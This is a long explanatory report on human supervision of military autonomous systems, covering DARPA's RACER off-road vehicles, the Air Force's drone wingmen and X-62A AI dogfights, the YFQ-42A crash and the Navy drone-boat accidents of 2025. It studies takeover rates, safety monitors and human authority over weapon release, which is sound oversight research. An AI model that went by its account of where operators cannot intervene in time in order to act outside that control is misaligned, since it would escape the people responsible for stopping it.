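In early tests of large vehicles, the supervisor often rides on board. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes trials in which software steered a Polaris MRZR, a light military off-road vehicle, over rough ground with a safety driver aboard. Unlike a remote operator, a driver in the seat can feel the vehicle slip or lean and brake without delay.

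Takeover counts from drivers aboard the vehicle don't predict how often a remote operator would step in. A remote operator may miss trouble, or may stop the vehicle more often because the picture is unclear. A driver aboard also has a reason to step in early, because they could be hurt. If the vehicle gets stuck, a driver aboard can try to free it, whereas someone has to go out and retrieve an empty one.

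DARPA's RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) moved the human supervisor out of the vehicle in stages. It began in 2021 and aimed for autonomous vehicles to drive off road as fast as humans do. Its initial speed target was based on the M1 Abrams tank, which programme manager Stuart Young estimated to average about 28 km/h across varied terrain, according to AFCEA, a defence electronics association.

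In the first experiment, in the Mojave Desert in spring 2022, teams completed more than 40 runs of about 3 km each and reached almost 32 km/h, according to DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022). In the third experiment, in March 2023, some runs had nobody aboard, and a safety operator watched from a chase vehicle. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) gives a total of 396 km in 24.6 hours, with speeds of about 40 km/h.

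That last figure is a peak. Dividing the distance by the time gives an average of 16 km/h. DARPA's goal for this phase was an average of 18 km/h with no more than one intervention every 2 km, or almost 200 over 396 km. The teams may have come closer to the speed goal than this average suggests, because the hours may include stops. Young said that the teams had raised their speed while reducing interaction with the vehicles, but DARPA did not give the number of interventions.

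The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, better tested whether the software could handle unfamiliar terrain. The teams had never driven there or seen sensor data from the area, and they got no practice before the official runs. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports more than 240 km of driving with nobody aboard, at up to 48 km/h, and equivalent results at night.

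Soldiers then used the vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a mock battle in November 2025. In *RACER's finish line* (2026), DARPA reports that its vehicles crossed complex terrain that autumn "without human intervention", but doesn't say how far they drove or how many runs failed. Young also said that retraining a model for new terrain, which used to take weeks, now takes a day. That helps a unit sent somewhere unfamiliar, but it leaves less time to test the new version before soldiers depend on it.

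### Tuning a planner from four takeovers

Takeovers can also improve a vehicle without replacing its driving software. The planner, the part of that software that chooses a path and speed, has parameters such as top speed and clearance from obstacles. Engineers normally set these by hand, and settings that suit open ground may fail in a narrow gap.

Researchers from the University of Texas at Austin and the Army Research Laboratory developed two ways to learn these settings from people. The first, APPLD, uses a demonstration of the whole route. The second, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) describe in *APPLI*, uses only interventions. For each takeover, it searches for the settings that would have made the planner behave most like the human:

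$$\theta_i = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,a)\in I_i} \lVert a - G(x;\theta)\rVert_\lambda$$

Here *I* is the record of one takeover, *x* is what the robot sensed, *a* is what the human did, and *G* is the planner's response under the settings θ. The subscript λ weights errors in speed and turning.

One of the researchers followed a small wheeled robot, a Jackal, around an obstacle course and intervened four times. Two interventions were necessary because the robot could not find a way forward, and two were optional corrections of slow or jerky driving. Each time, the researcher drove the robot back to where the problem began and showed it what to do.

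After one necessary takeover, the planner's top speed setting fell from 0.5 to 0.26 metres a second, and the padding it adds around obstacles shrank from 30 centimetres to 2. After an optional takeover, the top speed rose to 1.91 metres a second. Using the wrong settings could cause a collision, so a classifier checks whether the robot's surroundings resemble those of an earlier takeover. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.8, the planner keeps its default settings.

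| Source of the settings | Average time, training course | Average time, new course |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' defaults | 134.0 s | 109.2 s |
| Necessary takeovers only | 77.4 s | 71.0 s |
| Necessary and optional takeovers | 70.6 s | 59.0 s |
| Full demonstration (close to APPLD) | 78.0 s | 62.0 s |

Each average covers five runs, and a robot that got stuck received a penalty time of 200 seconds. Training on the full demonstration gave worse results than training on the four takeovers, probably because the human drove more cautiously than the planner on stretches that the robot already handled well.

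Wang and colleagues then ran the same settings on 300 simulated courses. With all four takeovers, the robot was significantly faster than with the defaults on 44 percent of the courses and slower on 3 percent. With only the two necessary takeovers, it was faster on just 6 percent. Without the confidence check, that version was slower than the defaults on half of the courses. A correction that works in one place can do harm elsewhere, and a vehicle that travels widely will encounter many places unlike those where its drivers took over.

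The results are for a small, slow robot, and they measure travel time more than safety. Driving back to where the problem began is also harder with a two-tonne vehicle, especially if it is already in a ditch. Wang and colleagues left takeovers that skip this step for future work.

### Trials with the 1st Cavalry Division

The Army is now giving learned driving systems to ordinary units. In August 2025 it signed agreements worth about $15.5 million with three companies, Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reports that each company would fit its system to the Army's light infantry vehicles and deliver prototypes for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026. Overland AI grew out of University of Washington research that RACER funded.

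In a separate competition, 20 of 40 teams won the chance to develop their systems alongside Army units between January 2026 and July 2027, according to the U.S. Army's *xTechOverwatch competition showcases autonomous capabilities* (2025). The Bush Combat Development Complex, which hosted the competition, says the rewards include a place in a 1st Cavalry Division exercise at the National Training Center in California. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles* describes one result, a contract to place Overland's vehicles with the division's units.

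On 14 April 2026, soldiers of the division tried Scout's driving model during a field exercise at Fort Hood, Texas, so that their feedback could improve the system, according to Winston's *The First Team tests autonomous vehicles* (2026). Three days later, a company commander and a supply specialist at the same base described a self-driving Polaris in an Army video, Stewart and Winston's *1st Cavalry Division tests self-driving vehicles* (2026).

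After a few days' use, soldiers can tell a company whether its vehicle is useful, easy to command and quiet enough, but they are less able to judge its reliability. Neither account of the April trials gives the distances driven or the number of takeovers. This gap matters when soldiers' feedback affects purchases, as it will when the U.S. Army decides on production of a group of infantry resupply vehicles after a trial with a unit planned for early 2027.

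### Calculating a takeover rate

The usual measure of reliability is the number of takeovers divided by distance. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) gives figures for two versions of an off-road robot that drove the same four routes. One planned its whole route with a global planner, and the other used a local planner that dealt only with nearby ground.

| Route | Global planner: distance | Takeovers | Local planner: distance | Takeovers |
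|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 335 m | 0 | 360 m | 3 |
| 2 | 386 m | 1 | 392 m | 2 |
| 3 | 810 m | 1 | 901 m | 8 |
| 4 | 220 m | 0 | 236 m | 1 |
| Total | 1,751 m | 2 | 1,889 m | 14 |

The global planner had 2 takeovers in 1.751 km, or about 1.1 per kilometre, and the local planner had 14 in 1.889 km, or about 7.4 per kilometre. The gap is large, but the global planner's rate is based on only two takeovers, so one more would have raised it by half.

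The takeover rate depends heavily on the route. The local planner needed 4.2 takeovers per kilometre on route 4 and 8.9 on route 3. The researchers also kept it away from quarry edges and other places where it might have been dangerous, so its overall rate comes from the safer routes. A programme that sends an immature system only where it is likely to cope will report a rate that makes the system look better than it is, even if nobody means to mislead.

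Differences in distance travelled can also distort the comparison. The local planner wandered, covering 901 metres on a route that a human drove in 765, and the extra distance lowered its rate per metre.

An average also doesn't show where the takeovers happen. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports the mean distance between interventions, the inverse of the takeover rate, but the safety operator tended to intervene often for short periods in only some parts of a mission. If takeover locations showed that a military vehicle needs help mainly at creek crossings, an operator could watch it only there.

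### Needless takeovers and missed ones

The takeover rate depends on the supervisor as well as the machine. Suppose a vehicle makes six serious errors in 10 km. A cautious driver catches all six and also steps in four times without need, for a rate of 1 per kilometre. A bold driver catches four, misses two and never steps in needlessly, for a rate of 0.4. The vehicle drove equally badly both times, but the bold driver's lower rate makes it look better.

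In one simulation, the most dangerous driving had the fewest interventions. *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* (2025) simulated a vehicle with an automatic monitor that could slow it or change its route. Without the monitor there were no interventions, and the vehicle strayed onto high-risk ground 12 times. At its most cautious setting, the monitor intervened nine times and the vehicle strayed once, but the average journey grew from 25.0 to 39.5 seconds.

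Systems that decide when to request human help have a similar problem. In *AnyTraverse* (2025), the software requests help when it is uncertain about the ground or encounters an unfamiliar scene, and the number of requests depends on how similar a scene must be to earlier ones to count as familiar. Requests levelled off as the software gained experience of most environments. This shows that more scenes had become familiar, but it doesn't prove that the driving had improved.

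An overly cautious vehicle can also need fewer takeovers without reaching its destination sooner. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) compared four versions of an off-road system on five courses. The simplest needed 16 interventions and took 504 seconds. A version trained only on demonstrations needed six interventions but took 519 seconds, because its confidence was too low for it to leave the main trails when necessary. The full method needed two interventions and took 326 seconds, a more convincing improvement because both numbers fell.

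### Replaying a takeover in simulation

Engineers can sometimes find out whether a takeover was necessary by simulating what would have happened without it:

1. They rebuild the ground from the vehicle's log and place a simulated vehicle where the real one was a few seconds before the takeover.
2. They load the version of the software that was driving at the time.
3. They let it continue with no human control.
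4. They repeat the run many times with small changes in speed, grip and sensor noise.

If the vehicle crashes in 90 of 100 runs, the driver was right to step in. If it crashes in two, the takeover looks needless, although a 2 percent risk may be too high if the crash would have been a rollover with soldiers aboard.

Missed takeovers are harder to find because the log has no entry for them. Engineers have to search the unassisted driving for hard braking, steep leaning or near misses, then replay those moments in the same way. If a slight change in speed leads to a crash in the replay, the real vehicle avoided one by luck.

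The method works best where the surroundings are well known. The Army is also testing self-driving cars on base roads at Fort Benning and Fort Hood. Nieberg (2026), *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, reports that people at Fort Benning will first drive the cars for several weeks to collect data for maps. Off-road vehicles often go where no such map exists.

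*High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* avoided this problem by reconstructing its test ground in 3D beforehand. A replay on such a model can estimate whether a vehicle would have rolled over. But the MRZR in those trials got its terrain and obstacle data from the reconstruction, and its only working sensor measured position and motion, so the test data cannot show whether a camera-driven system such as Fury would have detected a ditch.

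When a system relies on cameras, the simulator must generate new images as soon as the simulated vehicle leaves the recorded path. If tall grass hid a ditch from the real cameras, the reconstruction may contain only grass, and the simulated vehicle will drive across unharmed. The replay then labels a necessary takeover as needless. If engineers remove that takeover from the training data, the vehicle loses an example that might have taught it to avoid the ditch.

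Soil and plants cause further errors. DARPA distinguished obstacles that could severely damage a RACER vehicle from those that would do little harm, and a bush may belong to either group depending on whether it hides a rock. Soil strength varies over short distances and changes with rain, so a slope that was safe in the simulator may have been too slippery on the day. Someone can inspect the spot afterwards on a training range, but in hostile territory the operator's judgement at the time may be the only evidence of what was there.

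## US Air Force drone wingmen tested under remote supervision

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is developing jet-powered drones to fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. It is testing software that keeps a drone flying while its operator decides how to handle something unfamiliar, because an aircraft can't stop and wait for instructions as a self-driving truck can.

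The first two designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The Air Force wants at least 500 of these drones by 2032, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). Officials say the drones have met a goal of costing one-third as much as an F-35A fighter. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) puts the average price of an F-35A at about $83 million, which implies roughly $28 million per drone. The Air Force calls the drones semi-autonomous in the engineering sense, because they fly themselves under supervision.

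### What the operator can command

In April 2026, airmen from the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, operated the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The service set up the unit in 2024 to work out how to use the drones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*, the airmen used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the taxi and take-off, send new orders during the flight, and handle data and checks afterwards.

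According to The Aviationist (2026), the first generation of these drones can taxi, take off, patrol along set waypoints, return to base and land on their own. The operator chooses among such tasks, and the software flies the aircraft. To recall the aircraft, the operator orders it back to base.

Anduril skipped the older kind of remote piloting, in which a person on the ground flies the aircraft with a stick and throttle. When its YFQ-44A first flew, on 31 October 2025, an operator monitored it and could direct it "at the push of a button", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. General Atomics took what it called a "crawl, walk, run" approach. It operated the YFQ-42A's first flight, in August 2025, from a ground control station, and flew the aircraft's first semi-autonomous mission in February 2026. On that mission,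 an operator switched on the autonomy software from the ground console and then gave the aircraft commands for more than four hours, according to UAS Vision's *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone with Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*.

*Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) reports that Anduril expected its approach to let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process. The approach produces evidence about the autonomous software from the first flight, but it leaves out a period in which a human pilot could learn how the aircraft handles before the software had to control it.

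### Errors an operator can correct in time

A short list of orders is enough to correct slow mistakes. If an aircraft flying at 900 km/h turns the wrong way over an empty test range, an operator who takes ten seconds to respond can still send it a new route, because it will have flown only 2.5 km. But the list has no order for an immediate correction, such as lowering the nose by five degrees. The times below are approximate.

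| Error | Time to act | Could the operator help? |
|---|---|---|
| The mission plan sends the aircraft to the wrong area | Minutes | Yes, with a new route or a recall |
| The software proposes the wrong target | Until the missile leaves the aircraft | Yes, by refusing to fire |
| Two aircraft in formation converge | A second or two | Rarely, so the aircraft need automatic collision avoidance |
| The autopilot misjudges the controls just after take-off | A few seconds | Probably not, because the autopilot carries out every order |

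A stick and throttle would not help the operator much with the last two errors, because the link adds a delay and the operator still has to notice the problem first.

Operators may also be too busy to catch the slower mistakes. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming Air Force operators generally, and warned that the drones could make this worse (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). The first airborne controllers will be F-22 pilots. In October, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that one had commanded Anduril's drone from the cockpit for the first time that autumn. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. A pilot with eight drones could watch each one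 for less than an eighth of the time, because the pilot must also fly the fighter.

The aircraft therefore needs onboard protection against fast errors. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep a jet within safe limits. In a week of flights, the software completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human pilot gave the commands, so the tests are only indirect evidence of how well the software would restrain an AI.

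### The X-62A dogfight tests

The jet in those flights was the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards. The school and DARPA had used it earlier to test whether AI could safely fly a real fighter in close combat. The AI agents first practised in simulation, where they learned from a score. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts the number of runs in the "billions". The agents won all five of their simulated fights against human pilots, according to Defense News (2024). But the simulation had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the engineers had to add them before the agents flew a real jet.

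AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported that the team met no major problems but found some differences from the simulations. In September 2023 the jet flew practice dogfights for two weeks against an F-16 with a human pilot. It started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and nose-to-nose passes.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disengage the AI with a switch. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports that they never used the switch during the dogfights. Defense News reports more broadly that they never had to take over flying. They did intervene in another way, by changing from one AI agent to another to compare them.

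Accounts differ on the number of flights. Defense News reports 21 between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights, and Kohler also gives a total of 21, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 missions before the dogfights began. The Air Force's own total is probably the safer figure.

Twenty-one flights without a takeover is a short record. If the AI had needed a takeover on one flight in ten, it would still have had about an 11 percent chance of completing 21 flights without one. The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight, so the record covers many versions of the software.

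The jet had automatic limits as well as safety pilots. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot on the project, told The Air Current that these "safety trips" protected the jet very well and that the team had left them alone. If the trips stopped a dangerous manoeuvre first, the pilots would have had no reason to touch their switch. These accounts do not include how often the trips activated. Gray also said that every test was "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. The lack of takeovers therefore reflects careful planning as well as capable AI.

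Even onboard pilots would have struggled to correct some errors. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. If they were closing at that speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

In a later round of tests, Aerospace America reports, the crew took off manually and, once airborne, chose an agent and a scenario and "hit 'go' on the tablet", so the AI never handled a take-off in those trials. The Air Force still flies the X-62A with test pilots who can disengage the AI, as The Aviationist (2026) noted when Lockheed Martin tested missile-evasion software. Drone wingmen take off by themselves and have no pilot aboard who could disengage the AI.

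### The YFQ-42A crash

At about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. Flight tests of the design stopped for just over six weeks while the company and the Air Force carried out a joint review, but ground testing continued. In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), General Atomics blamed the crash on an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes, and the company announced on 21 May that flights had resumed.

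The drone wingman used a new autopilot that had flown only about 43 times, according to *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). General Atomics' president, David Alexander, explained that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on aircraft that don't manoeuvre hard. The wingman needed one that could handle tight turns without overstressing the airframe, so the standard autopilot's record was weak evidence of how the new one would perform.

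Trimble describes it as a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. Autopilots of this type contain a mathematical model of the aircraft and work backwards through it. They start from the movement the aircraft should make and calculate which control positions will produce it, so the result depends on having the right weight and centre of gravity (the point where the aircraft would balance). If the model puts the centre of gravity a distance *d* from its true position, the calculation leaves out a turning force of about

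$$M = L\,d$$

where *L* is the lift from the wings. Just after take-off, lift is roughly equal to weight. For an imaginary five-tonne aircraft, an error of ten centimetres has the same effect as hanging an unexpected 500 kg load one metre from the balance point. The autopilot can sense the resulting movement and correct for it, but near the ground it may run out of height first.

General Atomics has not published the size of the error, described the aircraft's last seconds, or said whether the software miscalculated or started from wrong data. If the data was wrong, the fault could return after a software fix if someone entered a wrong weight again, unless the new version also checks its inputs.

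Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* describes the drone's autopilot as separate from its mission AI. The autopilot is part of the flight software, which handles basic flying. Mission software from Collins Aerospace or Shield AI runs above it and turns an operator's general directions into specific manoeuvres. The review traced the crash to the flight software, so the crash provides evidence about flight control but almost none about the mission AI's judgement.

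No published account shows that an operator tried to intervene or could have done so. A General Atomics spokesman said on the day of the crash that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended" (*Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, 2026). He may have meant that the company had kept people out of the area, or that someone had sent a command to end the flight. The company has not said whether the aircraft was flying itself that day or was under direct control from the ground station.

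An operator would probably have had little chance of intervening successfully. An object falling freely from 100 metres reaches the ground in about four and a half seconds, and operators in the Sirius robot study needed about two seconds to react to a mistake. Recalling the aircraft would not have helped, because the faulty autopilot would have had to fly it back. A remote pilot with a stick might have had the same trouble, since the YFQ-42A's fly-by-wire software translates the pilot's inputs into control movements. The best time to intervene was probably before take-off, when an operator could have compared the autopilot's figures for weight and balance with measured ones.

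### Taking risk in testing

In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, argues that the crash and the response to it supported the service's approach, which he calls "failing forward". He describes it as accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". The Air Force would rather fly early, lose some aircraft over a desert and fix the faults than discover them in a war.

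The crash destroyed one aircraft and caused a six-week delay, but it exposed a fault that could have done more harm later. A drone's weight and balance change as it burns fuel and when it releases a missile, so an autopilot that handles these changes badly could fail over a battlefield or beside a crewed fighter. Buying from two companies limited the delay, because the airmen's trial of Anduril's drone went ahead in the same week as the crash.

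The argument holds only if failures in the test area harm nobody. Drone boats can endanger people during testing too if they share the water with crewed support vessels, as the US Navy's did in its 2025 accidents.

A more serious objection is that taking risks in testing protects future crews only if the programme waits for the results. If testers don't have time to find a fault, it goes into production with the aircraft, and future crews face that risk as well as the risk taken in testing. The Air Force cleared both drones for production on 17 June 2026, 27 days after the YFQ-42A returned to flight, when neither design had fired a missile or taken part in a large exercise. Alexander described the pressure in his interview with Trimble: "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick."

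Congress's audit office has criticised this habit across the Pentagon, though its criticism is not specific to the drone wingmen. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes entered a fast-track route with technologies that needed more time, which delayed the capabilities they were meant to deliver. In one example from the report, cited by Breaking Defense (2026), the Air Force decided in April to start producing the T-7 training jet, although most of its developmental testing won't finish until April 2028.

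The Air Force can reasonably defend an early order because the drones will not enter service until around the end of the decade, which leaves years for more tests, and because software is easier to change than an airframe once production has begun. But Helfrich's interpretation of the crash makes the schedule hard to challenge. If a successful flight shows that the programme is ready to move on, and a crash counts as learning, no test result is a reason to slow down. The Air Force could solve this by setting requirements in advance, such as a number of flights that the corrected autopilot must complete before the next production order. It has not published such a requirement for the YFQ-42A.

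### Production and missile launches

In the airmen's trial in April, "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training kept the YFQ-44A flying, according to Anduril. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, the unit's commander, said his airmen were "learning by doing", at a level of risk the service's most senior leaders had accepted. The trial tested procedures and logistics more than the software's decision-making, and the published accounts do not record how often the airmen had to correct the aircraft.

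The June contracts went to both manufacturers, and six companies will compete to supply the autonomy software (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). More competition may improve the software, but test results for one company's software may not apply to another's. If an operator rarely has to correct a YFQ-42A running one company's software, that is little evidence that the same aircraft would need as few corrections with a different company's.

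In July a YFQ-44A became the first of the drones to fire a missile, an AMRAAM, over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's Mark Shushnar described the sequence to Breaking Defense:

1. The drone took off from Edwards.
2. Anduril's software received a target track, meaning data on the target's position and movement.
3. An operator tasked the drone to engage that target.
4. The drone fired the missile as instructed.

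According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". The service made this commitment for this programme, separately from the Pentagon's general rules on autonomous weapons. General Dale White, who manages major weapons programmes, added that the drones can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". Those parameters determine how much control the pilot keeps. The software has little to decide if it is ordered to attack one particular track, but it would choose the target itself if it were permitted to attack anything hostile in an area. By Shushnar's account, the July test used the first kind of order.

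The YFQ-42A fired its first AMRAAM in November over the Navy's China Lake range in California. D'Urso (2026) reported the launch on 1 December in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*. Under the Air Force's commitment, a human operator must have authorised the shot, but no published account identifies the operator or specifies whether they were on the ground or in another aircraft. The Air Force release quoted by Rogoway mentions only earlier flights with inert missiles to check that the drone carried out operator commands precisely.

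Both launches were against a simulated "digital target", with no real aircraft to hit. They tested the link to the missile, the release and the operator's command, but not whether an operator could recognise a wrong target in time to refuse it, because there was no friendly or civilian aircraft to mistake for an enemy. Australia's MQ-28, a similar drone, struck a real target drone in December 2025.

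The Air Force has meanwhile made the flights more complex. In *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, Trevithick (2026) reported in September that the YFQ-42A had flown with crewed fighters. Shield AI's software has since flown several drones in formation and practised tactics for fighting enemies beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

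The latest step is Emerald Flag, the drones' first large exercise with crewed aircraft. On 3 December, Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two drones of each type had flown about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida to take part, probably accompanied by crewed chase planes. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit said in September that he hoped the exercise would build trust in the drones and show whether the radio and the target-designation button work properly.

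General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, had warned that fighter pilots would resist the drones unless they trusted them completely. But pilots can come to trust a machine after a few smooth flights, long before anyone has seen how it behaves when something goes wrong. Emerald Flag will be more informative if the Air Force also records each order an operator had to change or cancel, and why.

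## The US Navy drone boat accidents of 2025

In the summer of 2025, the US Navy tested self-driving boats off southern California with crewed support boats beside them. There were two accidents, one in June and one in July. In the June accident, a remote operator's mistaken command set a drone boat moving, and the man closest to it had no way to stop it.

Both accidents involved the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat from BlackSea Technologies. It can carry up to 1,000 pounds and travel 700 nautical miles at 22 knots (about 41 km/h), according to *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026). The boats were part of Replicator, a $1 billion programme that the Pentagon launched in August 2023 to field thousands of drones within two years.

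### The accident of 23 June

In April the Navy announced that authorised personnel would control the boats remotely as they left and entered the local harbours (Verbis, 2025, *Increase in Small Boat Activity, around Naval Base Ventura County, Local Harbors*). On 23 June support boats towed the drone boats out instead. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) gives the fullest account. The drones' engines were in neutral, and nobody was supposed to enable the autonomy software until they were well out to sea. Some of the drones ran software from L3Harris, a large defence contractor, and others ran Anduril's.

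The Navy put the accident at about 3:28 p.m., inside the Channel Islands Harbor Marina. Manson's account implies this order of events:

1. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message to one of the L3Harris drones. It disabled the safety lock that kept the boat from entering autonomy mode.
2. Autonomy mode came on, and with it a rule to stay 80 metres away from all other objects.
3. The drone lurched forward and sped away with the tow line still attached. It accelerated, slowed and swerved from one side of the towboat to the other.
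4. The towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water.
5. The drone turned back towards the towboat and picked up speed.
6. A second captain, who was towing another GARC, drove his boat between the drone and the man in the water.
7. A third towboat pulled the man out, three minutes after the drone had first moved.

The captain was not seriously injured and declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* credited emergency responders with the rescue, while Manson credits the third towboat. Neither account explains how anyone stopped the drone.

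The 80-metre rule makes sense at sea, but this drone was tied to another boat, presumably by a much shorter line. It could not follow the rule however hard it pulled, and a line pulling sideways can roll a small boat over. The rule doesn't explain why the drone then turned back, and Manson describes the reason as unclear. In a crowded harbour, moving away from one object may have brought it towards another.

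### The collision in July

Reuters obtained videos of the second accident and reported on it that August. One drone boat stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the footage shows the moving boat hitting a wave just before the impact, and the boat appears to continue on its course afterwards. The magazine identified the stalled boat by sight as a Corsair, made by BlackSea's rival Saronic, and the moving one as a GARC.

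A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the causes. Manson's account of the June accident supports the claim of human error. The operators' role in the July accident is harder to judge, because Reuters does not report whether software or a person was steering the GARC.

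If software was steering, it either failed to detect the stalled boat or detected it and failed to act, which calls for better software. If a person was steering, someone overlooked the stalled boat or didn't hear about it in time, which calls for better coordination among operators.

In either case, the test team was busy with one boat while another was still moving fast nearby. Stopping is usually the safest response to a fault, but a stopped boat is an obstacle to other boats. A standing order to halt every boat in the area whenever one stalled might have prevented the collision, if the command had reached them all.

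### Several firms' software on one boat

A GARC in these tests used at least two sets of software. The boat's onboard systems controlled the engine and rudder, while autonomy software from another company set its course. If a message between them is lost or late, the two can have different records of the boat's mode.

Such a mismatch could explain how one slip on the dock set the boat moving. Releasing a lock should only make autonomy possible, and starting it should take a second, deliberate command. But if the autonomy software was already commanding the boat to keep its distance and only the lock blocked that command, the boat would have sat in neutral until the lock was released and then moved at once. This would also reconcile Manson's account with the Navy's preliminary finding that an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on. It remains a guess, since Manson writes only that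 autonomy mode had "somehow turned on".

Replicator made such mismatches more likely because it aimed to combine many firms' products. In November 2024 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the programme, chose Anduril, L3Harris and a smaller firm, Swarm Aero, to supply software for coordinating groups of drones, DefenseScoop reported. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the military's repeated changes to the GARC's software had added cost and caused needless setbacks. In an earlier exercise in the Pacific, drones from different makers, linked by Anduril's software, sometimes coordinated poorly when out of the operator's sight.

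Dividing the work among firms also makes it harder to assign responsibility. BlackSea built the boat that capsized the towboat, and L3Harris supplied the boat's autonomy software. L3Harris told Manson that the operator who made the mistake did not work for it. Testing each firm's product separately could miss a fault in the connection between them, so someone has to be responsible for testing the whole boat.

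### Who could see the danger and who could stop it

The dock operator's command was itself a remote intervention. A data link that lets an operator correct a machine also lets the operator disrupt one that is behaving safely. A boat under tow with its engine in neutral needs only one remote command, an order to stop. If the link had carried only that command inside the harbour, the operator's mistake would have been harmless. The Navy could not have steered the drones remotely there, but a towed boat doesn't need remote steering.

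Software that controls large groups of boats gives an operator more chances to make this kind of mistake. L3Harris (2024) described its Replicator prototype as able to operate hundreds or even thousands of autonomous craft at once. With many boats on a screen, an operator can send the right command to the wrong boat. Manson calls the error on the dock a "fat-finger mistake" but does not say whether the operator picked the wrong boat or the wrong command. Clearer labels would help prevent an operator from picking the wrong boat, and a second confirmation before the lock opens would help with both errors.

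The people on the water were also wrong about the drone's mode. They believed they were towing a passive load, and a boat with its lock released looks the same as a locked one until it moves. This mistake, known as mode confusion, differs from the excessive trust in a working machine that contributed to the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003. The captains had good reason to think the autonomy software was off, so they weren't relying on it to work correctly.

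The towboat captain was in the best position to notice the drone moving, but he could not take control of it. The operator on the dock had a link to the drone but was further from the danger, and may not have realised at first that the mistaken command had caused the movement. At 22 knots, a GARC covers 80 metres in about seven seconds. The drone's actual speed is unknown, but at close to 22 knots an operator would have had very little time to notice the problem, work out which boat was responsible and send a stop command.

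DARPA handled this better in its off-road trials, where a safety operator followed the empty vehicles in a chase vehicle. The towboat captain was just as close to his drone but had no control to stop it. A portable stop switch with a short-range radio would have let him do so, and it would have kept working if a long-distance link failed, as the Starlink connection did during a Navy test that August.

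### The fixes

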